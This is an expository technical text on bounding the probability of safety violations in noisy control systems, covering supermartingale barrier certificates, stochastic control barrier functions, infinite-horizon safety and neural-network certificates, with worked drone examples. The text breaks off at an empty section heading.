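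### Quantities that do not rise on average

Suppose a gambler starts with £1, plays games that are never in his favour, and cannot go into debt. His chance of ever holding £20 is at most 1 in 20. If it were higher, he could stop on reaching £20 and end up with more than £1 on average, which is impossible when no game is in his favour.

The general form of this argument concerns a series of random quantities $W_0, W_1, W_2, \dots$ that are never negative and whose expected next value, given everything so far, is no greater than the present value:

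$$E[W_{t+1} \mid \text{history up to } t] \le W_t.$$

Such a series is a non-negative supermartingale. Ville's inequality, which the French mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939, states that for any $\lambda > 0$,

$$P(W_t \ge \lambda \text{ for some } t) \le \frac{E[W_0]}{\lambda}.$$

The proof stops the series at its first crossing, as Cosner, Culbertson and Ames (2024) do in *Bounding Stochastic Safety*. Let $\tilde W_t$ equal $W_t$ until $W$ first reaches $\lambda$, and keep that value from then on. Standing still cannot raise the expected value, so $E[\tilde W_T] \le E[W_0]$ for every $T$. If $W$ has reached $\lambda$ by step $T$, then $\tilde W_T \ge \lambda$, and otherwise $\tilde W_T \ge 0$. Therefore

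$$\lambda\, P(W \text{ reaches } \lambda \text{ by step } T) \le E[\tilde W_T] \le E[W_0].$$

The right-hand side does not depend on $T$, so the bound holds however long the series runs.

For a single step chosen in advance, Markov's inequality gives the same bound, $P(W_t \ge \lambda) \le E[W_0]/\lambda$. Ville's inequality bounds the probability that $W_t$ reaches $\lambda$ at any point in the run by that same value, whereas the union bound would add one such term for every step.

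### From a score to a safety bound

Let $V$ be a function of the state that is never negative and is at least 1 at every unsafe state. Suppose that it never rises in expectation from a safe state:

$$E[V(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t = s] \le V(s) \quad \text{for every safe } s.$$

If we freeze each run at its first violation, the scores $V(s_t)$ form a non-negative supermartingale, and a violation means that the score has reached 1. By Ville's inequality,

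$$P(\text{a violation at any time}) \le V(s_0).$$

*k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2025) credits this theorem to Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas (2007).

A machine under steady noise often has no certificate of this kind with a useful starting value, because the noise will push it out of its safe set sooner or later (a later section takes up infinite horizons). Engineers therefore let the score rise by up to $c$ per step on average:

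$$E[V(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t = s] \le V(s) + c.$$

For a horizon of $T$ steps, define $W_t = V(s_t) + (T-t)c$. The second term falls by $c$ at each step, which cancels the permitted rise, so $W_t$ is again a non-negative supermartingale up to step $T$. It starts at $V(s_0) + cT$ and is at least 1 at any violation, so

$$P(\text{a violation within } T \text{ steps}) \le V(s_0) + cT.$$

The bound grows linearly with the horizon, as the union bound does, but $c$ is an expected rise in a score and can be much smaller than the worst one-step risk.

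### One system, several certificates

Suppose that a drone holds its position beside a line. Its sideways error shrinks by a tenth at each step, and gusts add independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1:

$$x_{t+1} = 0.9\,x_t + w_t.$$

The drone starts at $x_0 = 0$, and a violation occurs when $|x| \ge 1$.

A natural first choice is $V(x) = x^2$, which is 1 at the limit and larger beyond it. Its expected next value is $0.81x^2 + 0.01$, which is at most $x^2 + 0.01$, so $c = 0.01$ and the bound is $0.01\,T$. The bound reaches 1 at $T = 100$, so it guarantees nothing for runs of 100 steps or more.

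Part of the waste comes from using the largest expected rise at every step. The score rises by 0.01 on average only at the centre, and it falls on average whenever $|x|$ is above 0.23. A sharper argument works with the margin $h = 1-x^2$:

$$E[h(x_{t+1}) \mid x_t = x] = 0.99 - 0.81x^2 \ge 0.99\,h(x).$$

The margin therefore loses at most 1% per step on average. If we set it to zero after a run's first violation, its average after $T$ steps is still at least $0.99^T$. The margin never exceeds 1, so at least a share $0.99^T$ of runs are still safe. The chance of a violation within 100 steps is at most $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 0.63.

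The score $x^2$ has a second weakness, which is that it overstates the danger of ordinary positions. At $x = 0.5$ the score is 0.25, although a drone there is five standard deviations of noise from the limit and usually drifts back to the centre. A better score stays tiny until the drone is close to the limit, for example

$$V(x) = \frac{\exp(8x^2)}{\exp(8)},$$

which is 0.0025 at $x = 0.5$. For Gaussian noise, the expected next value has an exact formula:

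$$E[V(x_{t+1}) \mid x_t = x] = \frac{1}{e^{8}\sqrt{0.84}}\exp\!\Big(\frac{6.48}{0.84}\,x^2\Big).$$

The largest expected rise per step is 0.0000515, at $|x| \approx 0.42$. With a starting value of $e^{-8} \approx 0.000335$, the bound is 0.0055 over 100 steps and 0.052 over 1,000.

This system is simple enough that we can calculate the union bound from the true probabilities. The position at each step is Gaussian with a standard deviation of at most 0.229, so the limit is at least 4.36 standard deviations away, and the probability of being beyond it at each step is at most 0.0000131. The table compares the bounds on the chance of a violation.

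| Method | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Worst one-step risk from any safe state, with the product formula | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| $x^2$ with a constant expected rise | no guarantee | no guarantee |
| $x^2$ with a geometric decline of the margin | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| $\exp(8x^2)/\exp(8)$ with a constant expected rise | 0.0055 | 0.052 |
| Sum of the true per-step probabilities | 0.0013 | 0.013 |

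In the first row, the engineer knows only the hazard from the worst safe state, just inside the limit, where the drone has a 16% chance of a violation at the next step. The product formula therefore guarantees a survival probability of only $0.84^{100}$, about three in 100 million. A certificate gives a better bound because it accounts for how rarely the drone gets close to the limit.

The best certificate in the table is four times looser than the plain sum, so certificates are not always tighter than the union bound. But the sum requires the distribution of the position at every step, which has an exact formula here only because the system is linear and the noise is Gaussian. A certificate requires the engineer to check one inequality for every safe state.

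### Dependent disturbances

The $x^2$ certificate remains valid even if the size of each gust depends on earlier gusts, or if the gusts aren't Gaussian, provided that each gust has mean zero and variance at most 0.01 given any history.

A lasting error breaks that condition. Suppose a misaligned camera makes the controller push the drone 0.05 to the right at every step in half of a fleet, and 0.05 to the left in the other half. The disturbance still has mean zero across the fleet, but each drone now hovers around 0.5 to the side it is pushed toward and spends about 1.5% of steps beyond the limit, over a thousand times the earlier figure. To cover this fault, the engineer has to calculate the expected rise under the worst push. For $x^2$, the rise increases from 0.01 to 0.023 per step, and the bound reaches 1 after 44 steps.

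### Searching for a good score

The bound in the example is sensitive to the exponent. Replacing 8 with 7 gives a bound of 0.0083 over 100 steps, and replacing it with 9 gives 0.19. A larger exponent lowers the starting value but makes the score so steep near the limit that a single gust can raise the average score sharply.

*On the Construction of Barrier Certificate* (2025) explains how tight a certificate can be. Dynamic programming computes the exact chance of a violation by working backwards from the last step. A certificate is an upper bound on that chance at every stage, so the tightest possible certificate is the exact chance itself, which depends on the state and the number of steps remaining. Computing it becomes impractical when the state has many variables, so engineers use a simpler function that lies above it.

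For systems with polynomial equations, a computer can search for a polynomial certificate. *A Barrier Function Approach to Finite-Time Stochastic System Verification and Control* (2019) lets the limit on the certificate's expected rise depend on the state, and can search for a controller that meets a chosen risk limit at the same time. *Controlled supermartingale functions for stochastic differential equations* (Ghanbarpour, Berger and Sankaranarayanan, 2025) lets the polynomial change with time, which gives sharper bounds than a fixed one. These searches scale badly with the number of state variables. Neural networks can also represent certificates, as a later section describes.

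### Using the score to choose actions

A control barrier function $h$ measures the margin of safety, so that $h \ge 0$ at safe states and $h < 0$ at unsafe ones. In a system without noise, a safety filter can choose the action closest to the controller's own that satisfies

$$h(s_{t+1}) \ge a\,h(s_t), \qquad 0 \le a \le 1.$$

The margin then shrinks by at most a fixed share at each step and never becomes negative. No action can guarantee this under Gaussian noise. Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, therefore require it on average:

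$$E[h(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t = s] \ge a\,h(s) + b,$$

where $0 < a < 1$, and $b$ may be negative. They assume that the disturbances are independent draws from a known distribution, and that $h$ never exceeds some number $M$ (with $b \le M(1-a)$). If $b \ge 0$, then

$$P(\text{a violation within } T \text{ steps}) \le 1 - \frac{h(s_0)}{M}\Big(a + \frac{b}{M}\Big)^T,$$

and if $b < 0$, then

$$P(\text{a violation within } T \text{ steps}) \le 1 - \frac{h(s_0)}{M}\,a^T + \frac{|b|}{M}\cdot\frac{1-a^T}{1-a}.$$

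The drone's margin $1-x^2$ has $M = 1$, $a = 0.81$ and $b = 0.18$, so the formula for $b \ge 0$ reproduces $1-0.99^T$. The theorem restates results that the control theorist Harold Kushner obtained in the 1960s, but using the bound in a filter is new.

In practice, a filter usually computes $h$ at the average next state, which is easier than averaging $h$ over all disturbances but gives a different number. When $h$ is concave (curved downwards, like a hill), the average of $h$ is lower, and for $1-x^2$ the difference is the variance of the noise. Cosner and colleagues subtract a correction to allow for this gap.

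Cosner and colleagues tested the corrected filter on a simulated four-legged robot walking along a path seven metres long and one metre wide. Of three controllers with 50 trials each, the corrected filter had the fewest and smallest violations. However, the theorem gives almost no assurance for this walk. With their settings, it bounds the probability of a violation within $T$ control steps by $1-0.99^T$. At 0.2 m/s and 20 control steps a second, the walk takes 700 steps, so the bound is 0.999. They acknowledge that their bound is often quite conservative.

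### Using the size of the noise

The expectation condition doesn't account for how much $h$ varies around its average, so two margins whose averages behave alike get the same bound even if one varies much more than the other.

Cosner and colleagues (2024) add information about the noise by means of Freedman's inequality, which the statistician David Freedman published in 1975. They assume that $h$ never falls more than $D$ below its expected value in one step, and that its variance at each step, given the history, is at most $\sigma^2$. In exchange, $h$ no longer needs an upper limit. If the expected margin shrinks by at most the factor $a$ per step, set $\lambda = a^T h(s_0)$. If it falls by at most $c$ per step, set $\lambda = h(s_0) - cT$. Then, as long as $\lambda \ge 0$,

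$$P(\text{a violation within } T \text{ steps}) \le \Big(\frac{q}{r+q}\Big)^{r+q} e^{r}, \qquad r = \frac{\lambda}{D}, \quad q = \frac{\sigma^2 T}{D^2}.$$

For example, take a margin that starts at 5, cannot exceed 10 and does not fall on average, with $D = 1$ and 100 steps. Ville's inequality, applied directly to the margin, bounds the probability of violation by 0.5 whatever the noise. Freedman's inequality gives 0.003 for $\sigma = 0.1$ and 0.10 for $\sigma = 0.2$, but 0.63 for $\sigma = 0.5$, so it is looser than Ville's when the noise is large. Its proof also uses Ville's argument, applied to an exponential score that includes the accumulated variance.

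The limit on the size of a fall rules out plain Gaussian noise. The bound can also be very loose. In one of the paper's examples, the system is $x_{t+1} = 0.99x_t + d_t$, where the disturbance $d_t$ has mean zero and never exceeds 1 in size. Starting from 0, the worst possible disturbances would take the system to −63 after 100 steps. The bound on the chance of falling below −30 in that time is about 0.03, but with uniformly distributed disturbances the true chance is below one in 100 billion. Much of the gap arises because the proof drops the term for the system's pull back towards zero.

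Jang and Kim, in *Upper Bound on Escape Probability for Stochastic Control Barrier Functions*, use only the mean and the variance, so their bound does cover Gaussian noise. They keep the condition with $a$ and $b$, here with $b > 0$, and rescale $h$ so that its variance at each step is at most 1. They don't require an upper limit on $h$. For a known start and any $v$ that satisfies

$$\frac{1+b^2}{2b} \le v \le \frac{b}{1-a} \quad\text{and}\quad v \le h(s_0),$$

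the result is

$$P(\text{no violation within } T \text{ steps}) \ge \gamma^T, \qquad \gamma = \max\Big(a,\ 1-\frac{1}{v^2}\Big).$$

They also cover uncertain starts and larger values of $v$. On average, the margin settles at $b/(1-a)$, measured in standard deviations of the noise. A machine that settles ten standard deviations from its limit therefore has a risk of at most about 1% per step.

That is a weak statement for Gaussian noise, where a jump of ten standard deviations practically never happens, but mean and variance alone cannot support a much stronger one. Noise that is zero on most steps and jumps by ten standard deviations about once in 100 steps also has a variance of about 1. *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025) has a similarly conservative one-step condition. It requires the barrier condition to hold at the next step with probability at least $1-\delta$. When only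 the mean and variance are available, it requires the mean to exceed zero by $\sqrt{(1-\delta)/\delta}$ standard deviations. For $\delta = 0.001$ that is 31.6 standard deviations, compared with 3.1 for a Gaussian, and the one-step guarantee still has to be multiplied over the steps.

Jang and Kim's main simulation, in which an air conditioner must keep a room below 25°C, contains a mistake. Their $h$ is the smaller of two linear functions, so it is concave, but they treat it as convex when they replace the average of $h$ with $h$ at the average state. This overstates the margin. Cosner and colleagues (2023) would subtract a correction here. The theorem is unaffected.

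### Gaussian noise and open-ended safe sets

The safe set of a robot that must avoid a pillar is everything outside the pillar, so the distance to it has no upper limit. Fushimi, Hoshino and Nishimura (2025), in *Safety-Critical Control for Discrete-time Stochastic Systems with Flexible Safe Bounds*, handle such sets under Gaussian noise by applying a decreasing function to $h$ before they use Ville's inequality. With an exponential, the filter must choose actions such that

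$$E[\exp(-h(s_{t+1})) \mid s_t = s] \le \exp(-h(s)) + c,$$

and the bound is

$$P(\text{a violation within } T \text{ steps}) \le \exp(-h(s_0)) + cT.$$

If $h$ is linear or quadratic and the Gaussian noise is added to the state, the filter can compute the expectation from an exact formula at every step. The theorem assumes that a suitable action exists at every safe state. Multiplying $h$ by a constant above 1 leaves the safe set unchanged and lowers the starting term, but restricts the choice of actions more. The drone's certificate $\exp(8x^2)/\exp(8)$ has this form, with $h = 1-x^2$ multiplied by 8.

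Fushimi and colleagues compared three filters on an inverted pendulum from the 2023 paper of Cosner and colleagues, starting upright and running for 100 steps of 0.01 seconds. The bound on the chance of leaving the safe set was 21.1% with the plain expectation condition, 0.16% with the square of the lost margin as the score, and 0.10% with the exponential. Each condition produces its own filter, so the bounds apply to different controllers. Still, the 21.1% is $1-0.9976^{100}$, the same geometric decline that made the drone's bound so loose, and has little to do with the noise being dangerous.

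They also steered a simulated vehicle past four round obstacles for 300 steps and reported a bound of 0.30%. Their method adds the bounds for the obstacles, and each of the four is 0.30%, so the total should be 1.2%. None of the 200 simulated runs hit an obstacle, which is consistent with either figure.

A small system from Jang and Kim's paper allows a direct comparison. The state follows $x_{t+1} = 0.9x_t + 0.5 \pm 1$, with each sign equally likely. The state starts at 5, and a violation means falling below zero. The fastest way to reach a violation is seven minus signs in a row, so the exact chance of a violation within seven steps is $1/128$.

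| Bound | Information about the noise | Does $h$ need an upper limit? | Chance of a violation within 7 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosner and colleagues (2023), with $h$ capped at 10 | Mean of $h$ | Yes | at most 0.71 |
| Cosner and colleagues (2024) | Mean, variance and largest fall | No | at most 0.55 |
| Jang and Kim | Mean and variance | No | at most 0.25 |
| Exponential score $\exp(-0.75x)$ | Full distribution | No | at most 0.11 |
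| Exact value | Full distribution | | 0.0078 |

The 2024 bound uses the tighter sum of variances from a footnote in its paper. It does poorly here because it doesn't use the constant push of 0.5 away from the limit. The exponential score follows the method of Fushimi and colleagues, adapted to noise with two values. Even that bound is 14 times too high, and over 100 steps all four bounds are nearly 1 or more.

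### When the controller has only an estimate

All these results assume that the filter knows the true state. A machine with cameras has only an estimate, and Cosner and colleagues (2023) list this as an open question. *Stochastic Control Barrier Functions under State Estimation* (2026) gives a bound for this case that splits the risk in two:

$$P(\text{a violation within } T \text{ steps}) \le \exp\!\Big(-\frac{(\tilde Y_0-\alpha^{-T}\eta)^2}{2V_T}\Big) + \sum_{k=0}^{T}\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\eta^2}{2\bar\tau_k^2}\Big).$$

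Here $\tilde Y_0$ is the estimated margin at the start, $\eta$ is a reserve for estimation error, $V_T$ is the accumulated variance and $\alpha$ is the factor by which the margin may shrink per step. The exponential on the left, which comes from a supermartingale, bounds the chance that the estimated margin ever falls to the reserve. The sum bounds the chance that the estimate is ever wrong by more than the reserve, where $\bar\tau_k$ measures the size of the estimation error at step $k$.

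The sum is a union bound over the steps, so once perception error is included, the bound again adds up a probability for each step. If the error has the same size $\bar\tau$ at every step, a reserve of $5\bar\tau$ makes the sum 0.40 over the 108,000 steps of an hour, and a reserve of $6\bar\tau$ makes it 0.0016. A slightly larger reserve is enough for a long horizon, but only because the formula assumes that large errors become rare as fast as they do for a Gaussian. A network's complete failure to detect a van is a different kind of error, which a reserve of a few $\bar\tau$ does not cover.

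## Can the chance of ever violating stay below one for ever?

If a certificate lets its score rise a little at each step, its bound on the chance of a violation grows with the horizon until it reaches one and is no longer a guarantee. A better score slows this growth but often can't stop it, because many machines are certain to have a violation if they run long enough.

### When a violation is certain

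Suppose that, from every safe state, the system has a chance of at least $d$ of leaving the safe set within the next $N$ steps. Cut the run into blocks of $N$ steps. A run that survives one block begins the next in some safe state, so its chance of surviving the next block is again at most $1-d$. Therefore

$$S_T \le (1-d)^{\lfloor T/N \rfloor},$$

where the brackets round down to the number of completed blocks. However small $d$ is, this tends to zero. (The hazard per block never falls below $d$, so the hazards have no finite sum.) Tkachev and Abate (2012), in *Characterization and computation of infinite-horizon specifications over Markov processes*, prove this for systems whose next state depends only on the present one.

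Gaussian noise of a fixed size meets the condition on any bounded safe region. For example, the drone must stay between −1 and 1 while gusts with a standard deviation of 0.1 push it sideways. Wherever the controller aims, the drone stays safe only if the next gust falls within a window of length 2. A gust misses any such window with probability at least $1.5\times10^{-23}$. No controller can lower this minimum, because it has to act before it can measure the gust.

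With that $d$ and $N = 1$, half of the drones could still be safe after 48 trillion years at thirty steps a second. Longer blocks give a more realistic limit, because moderate gusts in the same direction add up. From any safe position, this drone leaves the safe range within 20 steps with probability at least 0.000011, so at least half of a fleet has a violation within about 11.4 hours. By the union bound, at least half are still safe after 21 minutes.

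If the chance of ever violating is 1 from every safe state, no certificate can give a useful bound on it. A certificate here is a score that never rises on average, and its starting value is an upper bound on that chance. The score must therefore be at least 1 at every safe state.

The argument requires a bounded region. Suppose a robot starts one metre from a wall and drives away from it at 5 cm a step, with Gaussian errors that have a standard deviation of 10 cm per step. The score $\exp(-10x)$, where $x$ is the distance from the wall in metres, stays constant on average, so the chance of ever hitting the wall is at most $e^{-10}$, or 0.000045.

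### A set that the system never leaves

Tkachev and Abate also show that if a bounded safe set includes its boundary and the distribution of the next state varies continuously with the present state, the chance of staying safe for ever is zero from every state unless the set contains an absorbing subset. Once the system is inside such a subset, it leaves with probability zero. *Quantitative model-checking of controlled discrete-time Markov processes* (2014) reaches a similar conclusion for systems in which a controller chooses the actions.

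Such a set can exist if the disturbances have a maximum size. Suppose the drone's gusts never exceed 0.1. The controller removes a tenth of the sideways error at each step, so a drone that starts inside the limit always stays below $0.9 + 0.1 = 1$. But if the gusts can be anything up to 0.11, about 25 gusts close to the maximum in the same direction carry the drone from the centre past the limit. That sequence is extremely unlikely, but it has a positive probability, so a violation will eventually happen with certainty.

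Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, study independent disturbances with a known range and an unknown distribution. They assume that values near every point of the range have positive probability. The system then has a positive probability of staying safe for ever from some state only if the safe set contains a robust invariant set, which no sequence of disturbances can push the system out of. Their method finds such a set and uses sampled disturbances to bound the chance of reaching it safely. If the system needs at most $K$ steps to reach the set, and each of those steps succeeds with probability at least $1-\epsilon$, it stays safe for ever with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^K$.

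In one of their examples, the state must stay inside a disc of radius 1. The largest robust invariant set covers only 10% of the disc because it has to allow for the worst disturbance, which is 14 standard deviations from the average. With $\epsilon = 0.03$, the sampled method certifies about 87% of the disc, although its bounds weaken towards the edge. From a start at radius 0.45, it guarantees safety for ever with probability at least $0.97^2 = 0.9409$. The earlier finite-horizon method of Wu, Wagner and colleagues gives $0.97^k$ after $k$ steps, which is below 0.05 after 100 steps.

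The true probability from that start is much higher than 0.94. A disturbance would have to be almost five standard deviations from the mean to keep the system out of the invariant set at the first step, and even then it would not cause a violation. The guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence, because the sample might be unrepresentative, and it depends on the stated range of disturbances being correct.

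### Noise that fades and missions that end

Noise without a maximum size is compatible with lasting safety if it fades as the system comes to rest. A car's sideways error per step, for instance, shrinks as the car slows down and disappears when it stops. Tkachev and Abate analyse a simple case in which each step multiplies the position by a random factor:

$$x_{t+1} = (\mu + \sigma\xi_t)\,x_t,$$

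where $\xi_t$ is standard Gaussian noise and the safe range runs from −1 to 1. At $x = 0$ the system stays put for ever.

With $\mu = \sigma = 0.5$, the average of $x^4$ falls to 0.625 of its value at each step, so $x^4$ can serve as a certificate. The chance of ever leaving the safe range is at most $x_0^4$, which is 0.0001 from a start at 0.1. Tkachev and Abate show that, even though zero is a resting point, a violation is certain from every other start if the average logarithm of the factor's size is zero or more. This happens, for example, if $\sigma$ is 2 instead of 0.5.

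The chance of ever violating can also stay below one when a mission ends at a goal. Suppose an aircraft on approach has a 0.001 chance of a violation at each step and a 0.1 chance of touching down, which ends the run. The chance of a violation before touchdown is $0.001/0.101$, or 0.0099. Each new approach carries the same risk, so the chance of at least one violation over 100 approaches is 63%.

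### How a small modelling error changes the answer

Suppose a model with a robust invariant set omits a fault that has a one-in-a-billion chance of throwing the system out of the safe set at each step. Including the fault lowers the probability of staying safe for ever from 1 to 0. It lowers the probability of staying safe for one hour, at thirty steps a second, by only about 0.0001.

Tkachev and Abate give a general version of this argument. They conclude that measurements alone can't establish that a system will stay safe for ever, because a negligible change to a model fitted only to measurements can remove every absorbing set inside the safe region. Somebody has to know from the physics that the system cannot leave such a set, as with a parked car whose brakes hold.

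### A claim of safety with probability one

*Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (Clark, 2020; published in *Automatica* in 2021) appeared to offer another way to keep the chance of ever violating below one. The paper models motion in continuous time, with Brownian noise and a controller that reacts at every instant. Its zeroing condition requires the controller to keep the average rate of change of the safety margin $h$ at or above $-h$. Without noise, this keeps the system safe. Clark claimed that with noise the system would also stay safe for ever, with probability one.

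*Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems With Quantitative Evaluation of Probability* (Nishimura and Hoshino, 2022) points out that this contradicts *Safety-Critical Control of Stochastic Systems using Stochastic Control Barrier Functions* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2021), whose results imply a positive chance of leaving the safe set in finite time. It gives an example of a controller that meets Clark's condition but exerts no push at the edge of the safe set, where only the noise remains.

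Clark then helped to correct the result. *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (Clark and Fan, 2023) uses plain Brownian motion as a counterexample. The safe set is $x \ge 0$ and the margin is $h(x) = x$. With no control, the average rate of change of $h$ is zero, which is at least $-h$ throughout the safe set, so the condition holds there. But a path that starts at $x = 1$ reaches zero within one unit of time with probability 0.32, and within 100 units with probability 0.92.

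The flaw is in how the proof divides up time. Clark picked a level $\theta$ no higher than the starting margin and split the run into stretches where the margin is alternately below and above $\theta$. He then proved by induction that a comparison process stays below the margin on every stretch. This proves the result for the whole run only if the stretches cover all of it. But a Brownian path that reaches $\theta$ crosses it infinitely often in the next instant, so the stretches from then on have zero length and the induction never gets past that moment.

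The zeroing condition still supports a finite-time bound. If the margin's average rate of change is at least $-kh$ and the margin never exceeds $c$, the argument that gave the hovering drone's $0.99^T$ now gives

$$P(\text{no violation up to } T) \ge \frac{h(x_0)}{c}\,e^{-kT}.$$

Wang, Meng and colleagues state a bound of this kind, but they print $c$ in the exponent where $k</br>$ belongs. With $c$ there, the guarantee would depend on whether the margin is measured in centimetres or metres. In Clark's condition, $k$ is 1, so the guarantee halves every 0.69 units of time.

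### Control that grows without limit

Clark's paper also has a reciprocal condition, which uses a function $B$, such as $1/h$, that goes to infinity at the edge of the safe set. The controller must limit how fast $B$ grows on average. This version does guarantee safety with probability one, as shown by So and colleagues. Clark's original proof used the same induction over stretches, and they could neither repair that step nor find a counterexample to it. Their new proof uses a quantity called local time to add up the effect of all the crossings, without having to put the crossings in order.

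By setting $B = 1/h$, they derive a corrected condition on the margin itself. If $\tilde\mu$ is the average rate of change of $h$ and $\tilde\sigma$ is the size of its noise, the controller must ensure

$$\tilde\mu - \frac{\tilde\sigma^2}{h} \ge -h^2\,\alpha(h),$$

where $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. The right-hand side vanishes at the edge, so the controller must push the system inwards at a rate of about $\tilde\sigma^2/h$. Suppose that noise spreads a drone's position by 10 cm in one second. The drone must then move away from the wall at 0.1 m/s when it is 10 cm away, at 1 m/s from 1 cm and at 10 m/s from 1 mm.

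Even if the push becomes infinite at the edge, the system can still reach the edge if the push grows too slowly. So and colleagues consider a push of $\gamma\tilde\sigma^2/h^p$. If $p$ is below 1 and the noise doesn't fade, the system reaches the edge with positive probability. If $p$ is 1 and $\gamma$ is at least 1/2, the system never reaches the edge, so half the push that the corrected condition requires would be enough.

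Real motors can't supply this. Suppose that the drone's speed cannot exceed 2 m/s and it flies along a corridor three metres wide. In any one second, the controller can offset at most two metres of drift, so noise of more than five metres takes the drone out of the corridor. At 50 standard deviations that is fantastically unlikely, but its probability is positive, so the block argument makes a violation certain eventually. The example of Wang, Meng and colleagues shows that the noise is responsible for the unlimited push. For a system that drifts towards the edge, a reciprocal barrier requires only a bounded push without noise, but an unbounded one with noise. (Their formula doubles the noise term, which doesn't affect this conclusion.)

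Another problem is that a digital controller holds each command for a whole cycle. At thirty steps a second, a 10 m/s push given 1 mm from the wall moves the drone 33 cm before the next command. Even an unlimited push leaves a positive hazard if the noise over each cycle is Gaussian, as the gust calculation showed.

Nishimura and Hoshino describe the other way to keep a system in its safe set forever under Brownian noise, which requires the noise to vanish at the set's boundary. Designers can seldom arrange this, because disturbances such as wind do not stop near a wall.

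### Service life and mean time to a violation

A machine that is certain to have a violation eventually may still be safe for as long as anyone uses it. When the drone's limit is 1, the union bound keeps the chance of a violation below 1% for 25 seconds. If the corridor is 50% wider, so that the limit is 1.5, the bound keeps it below 1% for 62 days. A violation is eventually certain in both cases. The 62-day figure depends on the gusts being Gaussian out to 6.5 standard deviations, which would be hard to check.

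An engineer can use the finite-horizon bounds from certificates in the same way, by fixing the tolerated risk and solving for the number of steps. In the earlier example of the variance-based bound of Cosner and colleagues, with a standard deviation of 0.1 per step, the chance of a violation stays below 1% for 146 steps.

Researchers who study walking robots often use the mean time to the first failure instead. *On the mechanical contribution of head stabilization to passive dynamics* (2020) simulates walking on ground whose slope changes at random at every footstep. With any Gaussian variation in slope, however slight, the probability of a fall tends to 1 over time for good and bad walkers alike. The study therefore compares designs by the average number of steps before a fall.

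*Mesh-based Tools to Analyze Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies for Underactuated Biped Locomotion* (2019) computes this average for walking controllers that a neural network has learned. It divides the robot's states into a finite mesh and builds a matrix $Q$ of the probabilities of moving between them, as in the Markov chains for taxiing aircraft. If $m_i$ is the mean number of steps to a failure from state $i$, then

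$$m = \mathbf{1} + Q\,m,$$

because every run takes one step and then continues from wherever it lands, unless it has failed. In the earlier example with two safe states, the solution is 6.25 moves from state 1 and 7.5 from state 2. From the long-run mixture of surviving runs, the mean is $1/(1-\lambda)$, or about 6.95 moves, where $\lambda = 0.856$ is the largest eigenvalue of $Q$.

The mean time to a violation is a poor guide to early failures unless the hazard is roughly constant. With a constant hazard, a machine with a mean of 1,000 hours has about a 1% chance of a violation in its first 10 hours, and 37% of machines outlast the mean. But a fleet in which a tenth of the machines fail within an hour and the rest run for 1,110 hours has almost the same mean. In the earlier fleet with hidden faults, the mean is infinite because the sound units never fail, although the faulty ones soon do.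 *First Passage Value* (2014) therefore analyses the variability of such quantities as well as their mean.

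## How are such certificates obtained for neural network controllers with learned perception?

The certificates in the earlier examples were short formulas that an engineer can find by hand. If the controller is a neural network, the average change of a score over one step has no simple formula, and a useful score may be a complicated function of the state. Researchers therefore train a second neural network as the certificate, then run a program that tries to prove that it meets the required conditions at every state.

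Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, did this for machines that must reach a target without entering an unsafe state on the way. The requirement has to hold with probability at least $p$, with no time limit. The certificate $V$ is never negative and meets three conditions:

$$V(s)\le 1 \ \text{ at every starting state}, \qquad V(s)\ge \frac{1}{1-p} \ \text{ at every unsafe state},$$

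$$E[V(s_{t+1})\mid s_t=s]\le V(s)-\varepsilon \ \text{ outside the target, wherever } V(s)\le \frac{1}{1-p}.$$

For $p = 0.95$, the score must rise from at most 1 to at least 20 before a violation, and Ville's inequality limits the chance of that to 1 in 20. The fixed decrease $\varepsilon > 0$ ensures that the run ends, because each step lowers the average score by at least $\varepsilon$, and that average starts at no more than 1 and cannot become negative. The run therefore reaches either the target or a score of $1/(1-p)$ in at most $1/\varepsilon$ steps on average. Without a target, steady noise would often make a violation certain in the long run.

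### Training and checking in a loop

The method alternates between a learner and a verifier. The learner starts with a controller trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 in the target and −1 in unsafe states. It trains the certificate on a grid of states, using a loss that is positive wherever a certificate condition fails, and can adjust the controller at the same time. The verifier tries to prove that the conditions also hold between the grid points. If the proof fails somewhere, the learner adds those states to its training data and trains again, and the verifier uses a finer grid. The loop ends when the proof succeeds or time runs out.

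To prove the decrease condition between grid points, the verifier needs to know how fast everything can change. A function's Lipschitz constant is a limit on how much its output can change per unit of change in its input. Let $L_V$, $L_\pi$ and $L_f$ be the constants of the certificate, the controller and the dynamics. Moving a distance $r$ away from a grid point changes the present score by at most $L_V r$. It also changes the action by at most $L_\pi r$ and the next state by at most $L_f(1+L_\pi)r$. If every state lies within $r$ of a grid point $\tilde s$, the verifier therefore has to check

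$$E[V(s_{t+1})\mid s_t=\tilde s] < V(\tilde s) - rK, \qquad K = L_V\big(L_f(L_\pi+1)+1\big).$$

With illustrative constants $L_f = 1$, $L_\pi = 2$ and $L_V = 5$, $K$ is 20. If the score falls by 0.01 per step on average, $r$ must be below 0.0005. When each state variable covers a range of length 2, the grid needs about 16 million points for two variables and 216 billion for three. Distance here is the sum of the absolute changes in the variables, as in the work of Žikelić and colleagues.

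The computed constants are also larger than the true ones, because a simple bound for a network multiplies the constants of its layers, as if every layer amplified the same small change as much as it could. Žikelić and colleagues add a penalty to the training loss to keep these products small. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (2024) uses the logarithm of the certificate. For $p = 0.999999$, a certificate has to rise from 1 to a million, but its logarithm rises only from 0 to 13.8, so it can be much less steep.

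The verifier must also be given the distribution of the noise. It splits the noise's range into intervals, bounds the score on each, and weights the bounds by probability. The method of Žikelić and colleagues requires noise that is either bounded or made up of independent components. If the real noise has a different distribution, the proof does not apply to the real machine.

### What researchers have certified

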